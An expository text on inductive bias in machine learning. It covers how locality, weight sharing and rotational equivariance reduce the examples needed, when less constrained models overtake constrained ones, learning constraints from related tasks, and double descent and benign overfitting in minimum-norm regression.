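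Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. It does not have the rotation property, but it still treats all orderings of the pixels alike. Li and colleagues study a task where the input is a row of pixels, two of them white, and the learner must tell whether the white pixels are next to each other or separated by one pixel. With 1,000 pixels, a fully connected network trained with Adam needs at least 100 examples to get its error rate down to 25%. A convolutional learner needs seven examples for a 95% chance of making no errors.

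These tasks don't look much like recognising an object in a picture, and they don't show how much of the saving comes from locality and how much from weight sharing. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems. Each input has k patches of d numbers. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, plus noise, and the others contain only noise of variance σ². The learner has to tell the pattern from its negative. All three networks have one hidden layer with k units. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, and its last column is for k = 10, d = 100 and σ² = 1.

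| Network | Examples needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least σ²k²d | 10,000 |
| Locally connected | between σ²kd and σ²k(k + d) | 1,000 to 1,100 |
| Convolutional | at most σ²(k + d) | 110 |

Counting unknowns gives the same factors. A fully connected network has to learn the pattern in each of the k positions as a separate vector with kd entries, and each pattern appears in only one example in k. Estimating a vector with kd entries from m/k noisy examples gives an error of about σ²kd/(m/k) = σ²k²d/m. Locality restricts the vector for each position to its own d entries, which removes one factor of k. With weight sharing, all m examples help estimate the same vector, which removes the other. Lahoti and colleagues think the extra k in the upper bounds comes from how they analyse gradient descent. Because the error comes from noise in the examples, the saving in this task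 looks like a reduction in variance, although the theorems bound only the total error.

The lower bounds hold for training algorithms that treat rotated inputs alike, within each patch or over the whole input, depending on the network. An algorithm that looked for small patches on its own might need fewer examples.

In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) calculate exactly how many examples weight sharing saves. They assume that the true function is a small convolutional network, with inputs at P positions and D features at each position, and that the learner sees each example once and takes one training step on it. If the positions are uncorrelated and D is very large, a locally connected network goes through the same sequence of errors as a convolutional one, but P times more slowly, so it needs P times as many examples to reach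 any given error.

Locality also affects the number of examples needed, which is proportional to D if the learner's filter is as wide as the true one and to D log D if it is wider. With the wider filter, training stalls for a while at a point where the filter does not distinguish left from right, and only small random differences in the starting weights get it moving again. Mori and Weber also recount a 2021 result on kernel regression, in which locality determined how fast the error fell with more data and shift invariance did not. This fits Tahmasebi and Jegelka's finding that symmetry under a finite group multiplies the effective number of examples but does not change the exponent in the rate at which error falls.

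Neighbouring parts of real images are strongly correlated, which can cancel the convolutional network's advantage. In a simulation with four positions and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the locally connected network learned faster when both networks used the same learning rate. When Mori and Weber tuned each network's learning rate to the length of training, the locally connected network had the lower error after short training and the convolutional network had the lower error after long training.

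## How the best constraint changes as data grows

In the 100-feature regression, keeping only ten features gave a lower error than keeping all 100 below 1,901 examples, and a higher error above that. The standard argument predicts such crossovers in general, because variance shrinks as the training set grows but the error from a wrong assumption does not. A strong constraint that reduces error when data is scarce should therefore increase it when data is plentiful, so the best constraint should loosen as data grows.

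The best number of features can grow as the square root of the number of examples, N. Suppose the output depends on a long list of independent features, the noise variance is 1, and the feature in position j has a signal variance of 1/j². A learner that keeps the first r features has a squared bias of about 1/r, from the signal in the features it omits, and a variance of about r/N. Adding one more feature removes about 1/r² of squared bias and adds 1/N of variance, so it reduces the error as long as r is below √N. The best number of features is therefore about 10 with 100 examples and about 100 with 10,000. With 10,000 examples, the best choice has an excess error of about 0.02, while a learner that keeps only ten features can never get below 0.095, however much data it has.

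A soft preference has less influence as data grows, even if its strength stays fixed. In the scale example, the best strength k for the catalogue guess was the same for any number of readings. With k = 4, the guess makes up half of the estimate after four readings and only 1% after 400.

The learner that kept the right ten features stayed ahead of the unrestricted one however much data there was, because its assumption was exactly right. If the argument is correct, a less constrained learner should overtake a more constrained one when the constraint is wrong, but never when it is true, provided that both make equally good use of their data and computing time.

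### An early test on classification

Brain and Webb (2002), in *The Need for Low Bias Algorithms in Classification Learning*, tested part of this on seven public data sets with between 48,842 and 1.6 million cases. They repeatedly doubled the training set, starting from 32 examples and stopping below two thirds of the data. Three of their five learners were versions of the decision-tree program C4.5 with different settings, and a fourth combined many C4.5 trees by voting. The fifth was naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent of one another within each class and is by far the most constrained of the five.

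For each learner and data set, they compared statistical bias's share of the error at the smallest and largest training sizes. The share was higher at the largest size in 28 of 35 comparisons. They report a probability of 0.0003 that chance alone would produce such a result, but that calculation treats the comparisons as independent, and four of the five learners used the same tree program.

Variance generally fell with more data, as predicted. Statistical bias fell too, and more regularly than variance. C4.5 grows larger trees when it has more examples, so its constraint loosens automatically. Bias did not fall for naive Bayes, where it rose on six of the seven data sets. This may be the same effect as in Brown and Ali's stump example, where more data turns variance into bias.

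Brain and Webb also examined how changing C4.5's settings affects bias and variance. The two moved in opposite directions 190 times and in the same direction 59 times, and variance changed about twice as much as bias on average. They concluded that the learners of the time mainly controlled variance because researchers had developed them on small data sets. They did not report the training size at which one learner overtook another, so their experiment supports the mechanism behind the crossover but does not show a crossover.

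### Image recognition

The best-known crossover comes from image recognition. In 2020, researchers at Google compared convolutional networks with transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn from data which patches to relate. Transformers have much less locality and weight sharing built in. They were less accurate than convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images but more accurate after training on about 300 million.

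Ebtekar and colleagues recount that networks with less built-in structure have largely replaced convolutional ones. The number of images was only one reason for the crossover. Heavier data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) soon made transformers competitive on the smaller data set. Convolutional networks later matched transformers when researchers trained them on a very large data set with a similar computing budget.

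*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures how consistently vision models respond when an image shifts or rotates. Data set size, model size and training method affected this consistency much more than an architectural change meant to improve it. But the models were less consistent on test images than on training images, and the gap grew for images unlike the training data. A constraint learned from examples may therefore fail on inputs unlike those examples, while one built into the architecture applies to every input.

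### Rotational symmetry in molecules and proteins

Molecules provide a better test because we know that the constraint is true. An interatomic potential is a model, trained on slow quantum-mechanical calculations, that predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. If we rotate the molecule, the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A network whose outputs always transform in this way is equivariant. According to the argument, an equivariant network should keep its lead however much data there is.

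Many developers have nevertheless dropped the constraint, as *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes. The best-known example is the protein-structure program AlphaFold, which had equivariance built into version 2 but not version 3. The reason given is that randomly rotating the training data gives similar performance with simpler code and less computation. *Proteina* (2025), which generates protein structures, likewise learns the symmetry from rotated examples, using a transformer with up to about 400 million parameters.

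A network trained on rotated copies of its data still has a strong inductive bias, because the copies encode the same symmetry assumption that an equivariant network has built in. In Mei and colleagues' kernel theory, adding the copies and building in the symmetry give identical predictions and differ only in the computation they require. Comparisons between equivariant networks and data augmentation are therefore largely about computation and ease of training.

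*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to the task's symmetry, in modeling rigid objects that collide and fall. The training sets ranged from about 370 scenes to 37 million (2 million to 200 billion tokens, where each token is one face of an object's surface), and the computing budget was fixed. Without augmentation, the equivariant network had its largest lead on the smallest data sets. With augmentation and thousands of passes through the data, the standard transformer used small data sets as well as the equivariant one did.

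They then varied the computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, with practically unlimited data. The equivariant network's error was about half that of the standard transformer at every budget. The fitted error curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, but their slopes are too uncertain for this estimate to be meaningful. Comparing the models by operation count also favours the equivariant network, because its code used the hardware less efficiently, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time.

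**A growing lead.** Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules, with one pass through the data. Each kind's error fell as a power of the number of molecules and of the amount of computation. The table uses the fitted exponents to show how much more of each is needed to halve the error. The molecules column assumes that the network is large enough that only the amount of data limits the error.

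| Network | Directional information built in | Molecules | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | no symmetry constraint | 9.4 times as many | 132 times as much |
| EGNN | vectors | 5.9 times | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 4 times | 15 times |
| eSEN | higher-order directional features | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |

The constrained networks' lead grows with scale, and the networks rank in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measure computation in hours of training. The researchers also trained on only 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. In that experiment, augmentation stopped the unconstrained network from overfitting and restored its earlier rate of improvement, but the lead of the constrained network eSEN still grew.

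Symmetry alone probably doesn't explain this. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theory, a continuous symmetry speeds up learning by lowering the dimension of the problem. A molecule with 50 atoms has 150 coordinates, and rotational symmetry removes three. For a function with eight derivatives, that would raise the exponent of the error rate by only about 2%, which is consistent with Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's remarks on dimension. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN also improve at very different rates, even though all three build in rotational symmetry.

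The differences among these three may come from a further constraint. Equivariant networks represent directions only up to some level of detail, and *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) notes that a network with too low a level can fail to represent the true function. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh raised the level in eSEN from 2 to 4, the error fell faster with computation. The higher level loosened this restriction but kept the same symmetry, so the result agrees with the prediction that the best constraint loosens as data grows.

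Their experiments have limits. Each network had to fit on a single graphics processor, and the unconstrained network was not a transformer, because transformers were unstable in their tests. The networks also differ in much more than symmetry.

Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured how much of an unconstrained network's error comes from imperfect symmetry. They rotated the input, ran the network and rotated the output back. An equivariant network gives the same answer whatever the rotation. The squared error then splits into the error of the average prediction over all rotations and the variance around that average, as in the bias-variance decomposition but with random rotations in place of random training sets.

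When Shen and colleagues trained a force-prediction network on 950,000 molecules, variance fell to about 0.1% of the error within 10,000 training steps. It fell as quickly with 500 molecules, but with 500 or 5,000 it later rose again. For *Proteina*, trained on 225,000 protein structures, variance was at most about 6% of the error after a million steps. Equivariant networks can run 10 to 100 times more slowly than unconstrained ones, so Shen and colleagues conclude that unconstrained networks may reach a lower error in the same computing time.

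The small percentages are weaker evidence about sample complexity than they seem, because they measure the gain from averaging a trained network's predictions over rotations. That gain can be far smaller than the gain from training with the symmetry, as it was in Mei and colleagues' theory. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh similarly found that averaging lowered the unconstrained network's error by a constant factor but did not make the error fall faster with scale.

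**A crossover for some constraints.** In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) describe AllScAIP, a network that learns rotational symmetry from data and can optionally be given the angles and distances between atoms. They trained versions with 85 million parameters on 4 million and on 102 million molecules. The table shows the errors in energy (thousandths of an electronvolt per atom) and force (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström), with the equivariant eSEN for comparison.

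| Molecules | Error | AllScAIP, angles and distances supplied | AllScAIP, neither supplied | eSEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | energy | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 4 million | force | 6.88 | 7.55 | 6.78 |
| 102 million | energy | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 102 million | force | 5.10 | 5.23 | 4.76 |

With 4 million molecules, the supplied features lowered both the energy and force errors. With 102 million, they raised the energy error by 5% and still lowered the force error, but by 2.5% instead of 9%. The effect also depended on network size, because in a smaller network with 35 million parameters the features still lowered both errors at 102 million molecules. The training runs also differed in length, with 80 passes through the small data set and ten through the large one, so the larger set came with about three times as much training. The network without the features runs 3.6 times as fast.

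The comparison with eSEN suggests that AllScAIP gains from dropping the false constraint of strict locality, not from dropping the true constraint of rotational symmetry. AllScAIP without the features had an 11% higher force error than eSEN at 4 million molecules and a 10% higher one at 102 million, so 25 times as much data hardly changed eSEN's lead. For energy, AllScAIP was better at both sizes, probably because it relates all atoms in a molecule to one another. eSEN passes information only between nearby atoms, but electrical forces act over long distances. When Qu and colleagues removed the long-range part from AllScAIP, its energy error at 102 million molecules rose from 0.64 to 0.96, which is worse than eSEN's.

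Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained a plain transformer with a billion parameters on 4 million molecules, using as many arithmetic operations as for an eSEN with 6 million parameters. They describe the transformer's accuracy as competitive, and it trained in less time. This shows that an unconstrained network can compete with a constrained one, but they compared the two at only one data size.

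In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer a soft preference for symmetry by adding a penalty that pushes its internal features to change predictably when the molecule rotates. With 1 million molecules, the force error was 255 with the penalty and 600 with augmentation. With 4 million, the energy errors were similar, but the penalty still gave a lower force error. Training lasted only five passes through the data and the errors were far above those in the last table, so the difference may mostly reflect how quickly each network learns.

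Short training can also exaggerate an equivariant network's lead. In a study of how light scatters from small structures, *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026), the equivariant networks learned faster, so stopping all networks after the same number of passes through the data favoured them. Longer training narrowed the gap, although closing it would have taken an extremely large number of passes. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, cites results in which networks trained with augmentation were more accurate when data was scarce, but networks with built-in symmetry improved faster as data grew. If built-in symmetry only lowered the variance, we would expect the opposite. The tutorial advises against any general rule.

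None of these studies shows an unconstrained network overtaking an equivariant one as the training set grows with everything else equal. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) lists the choice between built-in physics and more data as unresolved. The practical case for unconstrained networks is mainly that they are faster and avoid the extra restrictions of equivariant designs. Unconstrained models in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, for instance, matched or beat published reference models with less compute, and their symmetry errors shrank as the networks grew.

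### Learning the constraint from related tasks

A learner can also acquire its constraint from other data, rather than having people choose it. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) describes a learner that faces many related tasks, such as recognising each character of a script. It starts with a family of hypothesis classes instead of a single class. Using examples from n tasks, it looks for a class that contains a good function for each task, then uses this narrower class for new tasks.

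In Baxter's main application, all tasks share a set of features computed by a neural network, and each task combines these features in its own way. Let a be the number of examples a task needs when the right features are known, and let b measure the complexity of the possible feature sets. Leaving out constant factors, the number of examples that suffices for each task is

a + b/n

If a is 100 and b is 10,000, a learner needs 10,100 examples to learn a single task. If it trains on 100 tasks together, it needs 200 examples of each, because it uses the examples from all the tasks to find the features. To be confident that the features will also work on a new task, it needs to train on a number of tasks proportional to b. These are upper bounds, but Baxter also proves a lower bound of the same form on the number of examples per task when the features take yes-or-no values.

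Baxter describes an experiment in which a learner acquired a similarity measure from 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others. Geman and colleagues had to design their similarity measure for digits by hand.

In Baxter's model, the number of tasks determines whether learning them together reduces the total number of examples or only moves examples from the new task to the earlier ones. Learning 100 tasks separately takes 100 × 10,100 = 1,010,000 examples, and learning them together takes 20,000, so we save most of the examples if we want to solve all 100 tasks anyway.

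The objection is stronger if the earlier tasks are useful only as preparation. Suppose the learner needs 10,000 of them, with 101 examples each. It then uses 1,010,000 examples to save 10,000 on each new task, so it needs 101 new tasks to save as many examples as it used. For a single new task, the objection is correct, and the total is about 100 times what learning from scratch would take. Even then, the preparation can be worthwhile if the earlier examples are easy to collect and the new ones are hard to collect.

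TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data described in *Nature* in 2025, takes this to an extreme. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial tables generated by a computer program, each with its own prediction task. Given a real table of up to 10,000 rows, it predicts the missing outputs without further training. In classification tests, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods did after four hours of tuning. Its pretraining used no real examples, so its assumptions came from the program that generated the tables. TabPFN therefore replaces real examples with computing time and human choices about what tables usually look like.

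Baxter's guarantee applies only if the new task comes from the same environment as the earlier ones. Wagner, Feder and Abend (2024), in *Exploring the Learning Capabilities of Language Models using LEVERWORLDS*, tested language models on a task far from ordinary text. The learner sees descriptions of weights on a lever and must estimate the probability that it tips left, with one of the distances hidden. Language models pretrained on text, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, learned the task after further training on examples and did much better than models that started from random parameters. But the pretrained models needed considerably more examples than logistic regression or a method with the law of the lever built in. When GPT-4 received the examples in its prompt instead, its probabilities were wrong by 0.21 on average. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer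 ones may do better, but the experiment shows that a large amount of pretraining data does not guarantee a well-matched constraint.

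## Why variance can fall as neural networks grow

In 1992, Geman and colleagues wrote that "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units", which are the units between a network's inputs and outputs. Later measurements mostly contradict the claim about variance. The number of hidden units in a layer is its width. If premise 2 of the standard argument is right, a network with more units should have higher variance and need more training examples, because it can represent more functions and so seems to have a weaker inductive bias.

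### What the 1992 experiments measured

Geman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, after flipping each pixel with probability 0.2 to make the task harder. For nearly every width, they trained 50 networks on 200 digits each and tested them on 600 others. Bias fell as width grew, and variance also dipped at the largest widths, which went up to 24 units. They attributed the dip to incomplete training, partly due to their decision to stop early. They had also chosen the number of training steps that minimized total error at each width, so the number of steps changed along with width.

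*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* points out that the variance falls over roughly the last two thirds of the plot. Overparameterisation may be the reason. With 256 pixels, ten outputs and h hidden units, the network has 267h + 10 adjustable weights. The 200 training digits supply 2,000 output values to fit, so a network with eight or more hidden units has more weights than output values. The variance fell in about that range, although the early stopping makes it hard to be sure of the cause.

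Geman and colleagues had better evidence from an artificial task, in which the network had to tell whether a point lay above or below a sine curve. They used 100 examples and one to 15 hidden units. When they made some labels ambiguous, the single-unit network had the lowest error, because its variance was smallest. When the labels were exact, 15 units did best. Even in this task, the thesis reads the plot for exact labels as showing that variance falls from seven units upwards.

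### Measuring variance in wider networks

Neal, Mittal and colleagues repeated the measurement with much wider networks in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018). Neal also wrote the thesis, so the two are not independent. They trained networks with one hidden layer on five tasks: three standard image sets, a set of only 100 digits, and a regression on 80 noisy points from a sine curve. For each width, they drew 50 training sets by sampling with replacement from the full set and trained one network on each. They left out the usual penalties on large weights and kept training long after the networks fitted every example.

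Bias and variance both fell as the networks got wider on all five tasks. On the sine curve, with widths from five to 10,000 units, the narrow networks learned visibly different functions from different training sets, while the widest learned nearly the same function each time. The trend also held with a different training algorithm.

The result depends on how the networks are trained. On the set of 100 digits, Neal and colleagues tuned the training step size for each width. When they used one step size for all widths, the variance fell and then rose as width grew, and the bias did not fall steadily. Deeper networks, which have more layers, had lower bias but, unlike wider ones, slightly higher variance. Going from 25 to 200 layers raised the test error by only about 0.1%.

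Training involves chance as well as data, because the weights start at random values. Two networks trained on the same examples therefore give different predictions, and Neal and colleagues count this as variance too. Suppose training set A leads to predictions of 4 and 6 from two random starts, and training set B to predictions of 9 and 13. The total variance is 11.5. The variance between starts is 1 for set A and 4 for set B, or 2.5 on average. The averages for the two sets are 5 and 11, and their variance is 9. The two parts add up to the total:

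variance = variance from random starts + variance from the training set

They estimated both parts of the variance by training 100 networks at each width, using ten training sets and ten random starts for each set. As the networks grew, the part from random starts shrank towards zero, while the part from the training set rose slowly and then levelled off. Premise 2 is about the part from the training set. On that reading, the 1992 claim was partly right, because a wider network does depend somewhat more on its data, up to a point. Total variance still falls because the part from random starts shrinks by more than the part from the training set grows.

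We can remove the variance from random initialization without any new examples by training many networks on the same data and averaging their predictions.

### Variance that rises and then falls

In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured how variance changes with width in ResNet34, a practical 34-layer convolutional network for images. They varied its width setting, normally 16, from 2 to 64. For each width, they split the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR10 training set into two disjoint halves and trained a network on each. They did this for three random splits, which gave six networks per width.

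The bias fell steadily with width, while the variance rose to a peak and then fell. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with other networks, other image datasets and a different loss. The shape of the total error depends on which term is larger. With ResNet34, the bias was much larger than the variance, so the total error fell throughout. When they replaced some of the training labels with random ones, the variance grew, and the total error fell, rose and fell again.

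They also proved the pattern for a simple model, a two-layer linear network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Suppose there are d inputs, far more than d examples and no noise. A network of width p sees only p random combinations of the inputs. If γ is the ratio p/d, and γ is below 1, the model has, for a signal of variance 1 and a negligible penalty on the weights,

squared bias = (1 − γ)²

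variance = γ(1 − γ)

The variance is highest when the network's width p is half the input dimension d, and it falls to zero when p reaches d. All of it comes from the random first layer. This is an exception to premise 3, because the formula assumes unlimited data, yet the variance remains.

### Double descent

The fall, rise and second fall of the total error is called double descent. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* as a general curve that includes the textbook U-shaped curve. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises to a peak around the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough capacity to fit every training example exactly. The error falls again as the model grows further.

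According to *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, a 2019 study led by Preetum Nakkiran found the same curve in convolutional networks and transformers. Yang and colleagues note that in modern networks the peak often appears only after researchers deliberately add wrong labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stresses that these findings are consistent with the bias-variance decomposition, since double descent largely reflects how the variance term behaves. They do contradict the belief that variance must grow with the number of parameters.

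### Minimum-norm regression

Linear regression is simple enough that we can calculate the whole curve. Suppose there are 100 training examples, noise of variance 1, and d independent Gaussian features of variance 1. The squares of the true coefficients sum to r² for every d, so r² is the variance of the signal.

With fewer than 99 features, least squares has no bias, and the earlier formula gives a variance of d/(99 − d). With more than 100 features, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Of these, gradient descent starting from zero always reaches the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

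To find how much noise this solution picks up, we can repeat the earlier calculation with examples and features swapped. The cost of fitting one example's noise is 1 divided by the sum of squares of the part of that example that the other 99 cannot reproduce. This part has d − 99 dimensions, so the average cost is 1/(d − 101). For 100 examples,

variance from noise = 100/(d − 101)

The variance from noise is 10 with 90 features, infinite with 99 to 101, and 10 again with 111. It falls to 1.01 with 200 features and 0.11 with 1,000.

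The learner also loses some of the signal. As in the earlier example with 500,500 products, the minimum-norm solution recovers on average only part of each true coefficient, here a fraction 100/d, which gives

squared bias = r²(1 − 100/d)²

The choice of training inputs adds a variance of r²(100/d)(1 − 100/d), and this variance plus the squared bias equals r²(1 − 100/d). Some papers call that sum the bias because they hold the training inputs fixed and average only over the noise. The table uses r² = 4.

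| Features | Variance from noise | Variance from the inputs | Squared bias | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 111 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 10.40 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 3.24 | 3.71 |

A small example shows why extra features can reduce variance. Suppose two training examples have the feature values (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The true output is zero for both, but noise makes the observed outputs 0.5 and −0.5. The only coefficients that fit exactly are 10.5 and −10, which are large because a difference of 0.1 in the second feature has to produce a difference of 1 in the output. If we add a third feature, with the value 1 for the first example and −1 for the second, the coefficients 0, 0 and 0.5 also fit exactly, and the sum of their squares is 0.25 instead of about 210.

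Adding a feature can never increase the norm of the minimum-norm solution, because the learner can give the new feature a coefficient of zero. It usually decreases the norm, because the learner can spread the same fit over more coefficients, as *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* explains. Past the interpolation threshold, a larger model therefore has a stronger soft preference for small solutions, even though its hypothesis class is also larger. Premise 2 holds here if we measure the inductive bias by the strength of that preference, but fails if we measure it by the number of parameters.

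The stronger pull doesn't help much in this example. With 200 features the excess error is 3.01, compared with 4 for a learner that always predicts zero. The pull is the same in every direction, so it shrinks the signal along with the noise, and with 1,000 features it removes 90% of each coefficient. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* shows that for features like these the lowest error always occurs with fewer features than examples. Well-tuned ridge regression also beats the minimum-norm solution at every number of features.

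The same peak appears when we fix the model and add data. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, considers 1,000 features, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The excess error rises from 0.19 with 900 examples to 1.11 with 990. This complicates the idea of sample complexity, because a larger sample can fail where a smaller one succeeds. For a tolerance of 0.2, the learner first succeeds with about 865 examples, fails again from about 925, and succeeds for good only from about 1,050. Someone who collected 1,000 examples to be safe would get a useless model.

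### When exact fitting does little harm

Fitting the training data exactly can be nearly harmless if the features have very unequal variances and the signal lies in the strong ones. Suppose there are still 100 examples and the noise has variance 1. Ten strong features, each with variance 1, carry the whole signal. The other 10,000 features are weak, each with variance 0.0001, and have no effect on the output, but the learner isn't given this information.

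The minimum-norm solution fits all 100 examples exactly, noise included. A weak feature needs a coefficient 100 times as large as a strong one to have the same effect, so the solution fits as much as possible with the strong features. The remainder is mostly noise, with a sum of squares of about 90, and the weak features together fit it on the training set. On a new example, their 10,000 small contributions almost cancel and add an error of only about 90/10,000, or 0.009. Estimating the ten strong coefficients adds about 0.11, so the excess error is about 0.12, compared with 0.11 for a learner that knew the right ten features in advance.

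If only 200 weak features shared the same total variance, the noise would be spread across too few features, and the excess error would be about 1.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which feature variances make this possible. Overparameterisation is essential. There have to be many more directions than examples, their total variance has to be small compared with the number of examples, and the weak ones have to be numerous and similar in size. They measure this last property by an effective rank, which *Benign-Overfitting in Conditional Average Treatment Effect Prediction with Linear Regression* (2022) writes out as

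R = (sum of the weak variances)² / (sum of their squares)

In the example, R is 10,000, the number of weak features. Fitting the training data exactly adds little error when there are far fewer strong features than examples and R is much larger than the number of examples.

Many natural sequences of variances don't qualify. Suppose the j-th feature has a variance of 1/j². If we count the first k features as strong, R for the rest is about 3k. Then k would have to be far below 100 and 3k far above it, which is impossible. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) calls the intermediate case "tempered" overfitting, where the learned function is roughly right but fitting the noise clearly hurts. It reserves "catastrophic" for cases like the peak of double descent, where the function passes through every training point and is wrong everywhere else.

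Overfitting can also be called "benign" when the model has learned little. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) compares the exact fit with the best-tuned ridge regression, and its guarantee holds whether or not either learns the task. With 10,000 equally strong features and 100 examples, the exact fit is nearly as good as tuned ridge regression, but it recovers only 1% of each coefficient. Bartlett and colleagues' condition on the total variance rules this case out.

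Features with the right structure may arise in practice when many measurements reflect a few hidden variables. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* analyses a model in which every new feature is another noisy measurement of the same hidden variables. For natural settings of the model, the error keeps falling as features are added beyond the number of examples, and the best ridge penalty approaches zero as the number of features becomes very large.

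Lavie and colleagues illustrate how the inductive bias shifts from the number of parameters to the size of the solution by fitting polynomials to noisy samples of curves, with Legendre polynomials as features. Under the usual scaling, the Legendre polynomial of degree j has a mean square of 1/(2j + 1), so a term of degree 10 needs a coefficient about 4.6 times as large as a constant term does to have the same effect. A learner biased toward small coefficients is therefore biased toward low degrees. Lavie and colleagues strengthened or weakened this bias by rescaling the polynomials.

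When there were fewer polynomials than samples, the error depended strongly on the number of polynomials and not on the scaling. When there were more polynomials than samples, any sufficiently large number worked about equally well. The scaling then affected the error, but only slightly over a wide range of values. The paper concludes that the overparameterised regime is the practical choice for models that are too expensive to train more than once.

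### What a parameter count leaves out

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) object that double descent plots put two different things on one axis. They re-ran the experiments of Belkin, Hsu, Ma and colleagues on models other than neural networks, using 10,000 handwritten digits.

Decision trees are the clearest case. In the original plot, parameters are first added by growing more leaves on one tree. Once the tree has as many leaves as it can use, the only way to add parameters is to average several trees. Curth and colleagues found that the error has an ordinary U or L shape as leaves are added to a fixed number of trees, but only falls as trees are added with the number of leaves fixed. The second descent starts where the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

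In linear regression the switch is hidden. Curth and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step uses only the inputs to condense the features into as many combinations as there are examples. The second runs ordinary least squares on those combinations. With 100 examples, the procedure therefore fits 100 coefficients whether there are 200 features or 1,000. Extra features change only the quality of the combinations. By controlling the two steps separately, Curth and colleagues placed several peaks in the error curve where they chose.

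They propose counting effective parameters instead. All of these models predict a weighted sum of the training outputs, and the effective number is

p = n × (average over new inputs of the sum of squared weights)

where n is the number of examples. For k-nearest neighbours, each of k outputs has a weight of 1/k, so p is n/k. For the regression above, p is 1,000 with 90 features, 1,000 with 111, 101 with 200 and 11 with 1,000. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against p, the second descent folded back into a U-shaped curve.

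This restores the textbook picture, but only by definition. For fixed weights, the variance from noise is the noise variance times p/n, so it increases with the number of effective parameters, p. Premise 2 becomes true, but we can no longer use it to predict variance from the model's design, because we need the variance to know how constrained the learner is. Curth and colleagues also limit their claim to models other than deep networks.

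Double descent can occur even when the model's size is fixed. According to *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022), the error of ridge regression with a fixed set of features can fall, rise and fall again as the penalty gets weaker. Each feature has its own U-shaped error curve, and if the features differ in scale, the curves reach their minima at different penalties, so their sum can have two dips.

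### Which variance causes the peak

People disagree about which papers show rising bias and which show rising variance largely because they define the two terms differently. In the regression table, the 200-feature model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2.01. If we define both with the training inputs held fixed, the same model has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 1.01.

In more complicated models, the choice can reverse the conclusion. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) studies regression on features from a randomly weighted network layer. Earlier analyses of this model held the inputs and the random weights fixed, and found that bias and variance both become infinite at the interpolation threshold. An infinite bias makes little sense if bias measures wrong assumptions, since a larger model should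 not have worse ones. Adlam and Pennington show that the older "bias" contains variance terms. Splitting the variance by its sources, such as the random weights and the sampled data, gives a bias that behaves as the name suggests. Yang and colleagues found the same when they averaged over the whole training set, with their measured bias falling steadily.

### Frozen and learned features

Linear regression helps explain some very wide neural networks because they are almost linear in their parameters. If training moves each weight only slightly, the change in the output is approximately a weighted sum of the changes in the weights. Each weight then corresponds to a feature whose value is how strongly the output responds to that weight. Gradient descent finds the smallest change in the weights that fits the data, so the minimum-norm analysis applies. The network's kernel, which measures how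 much training on one example changes the prediction for another, stays at its starting value.

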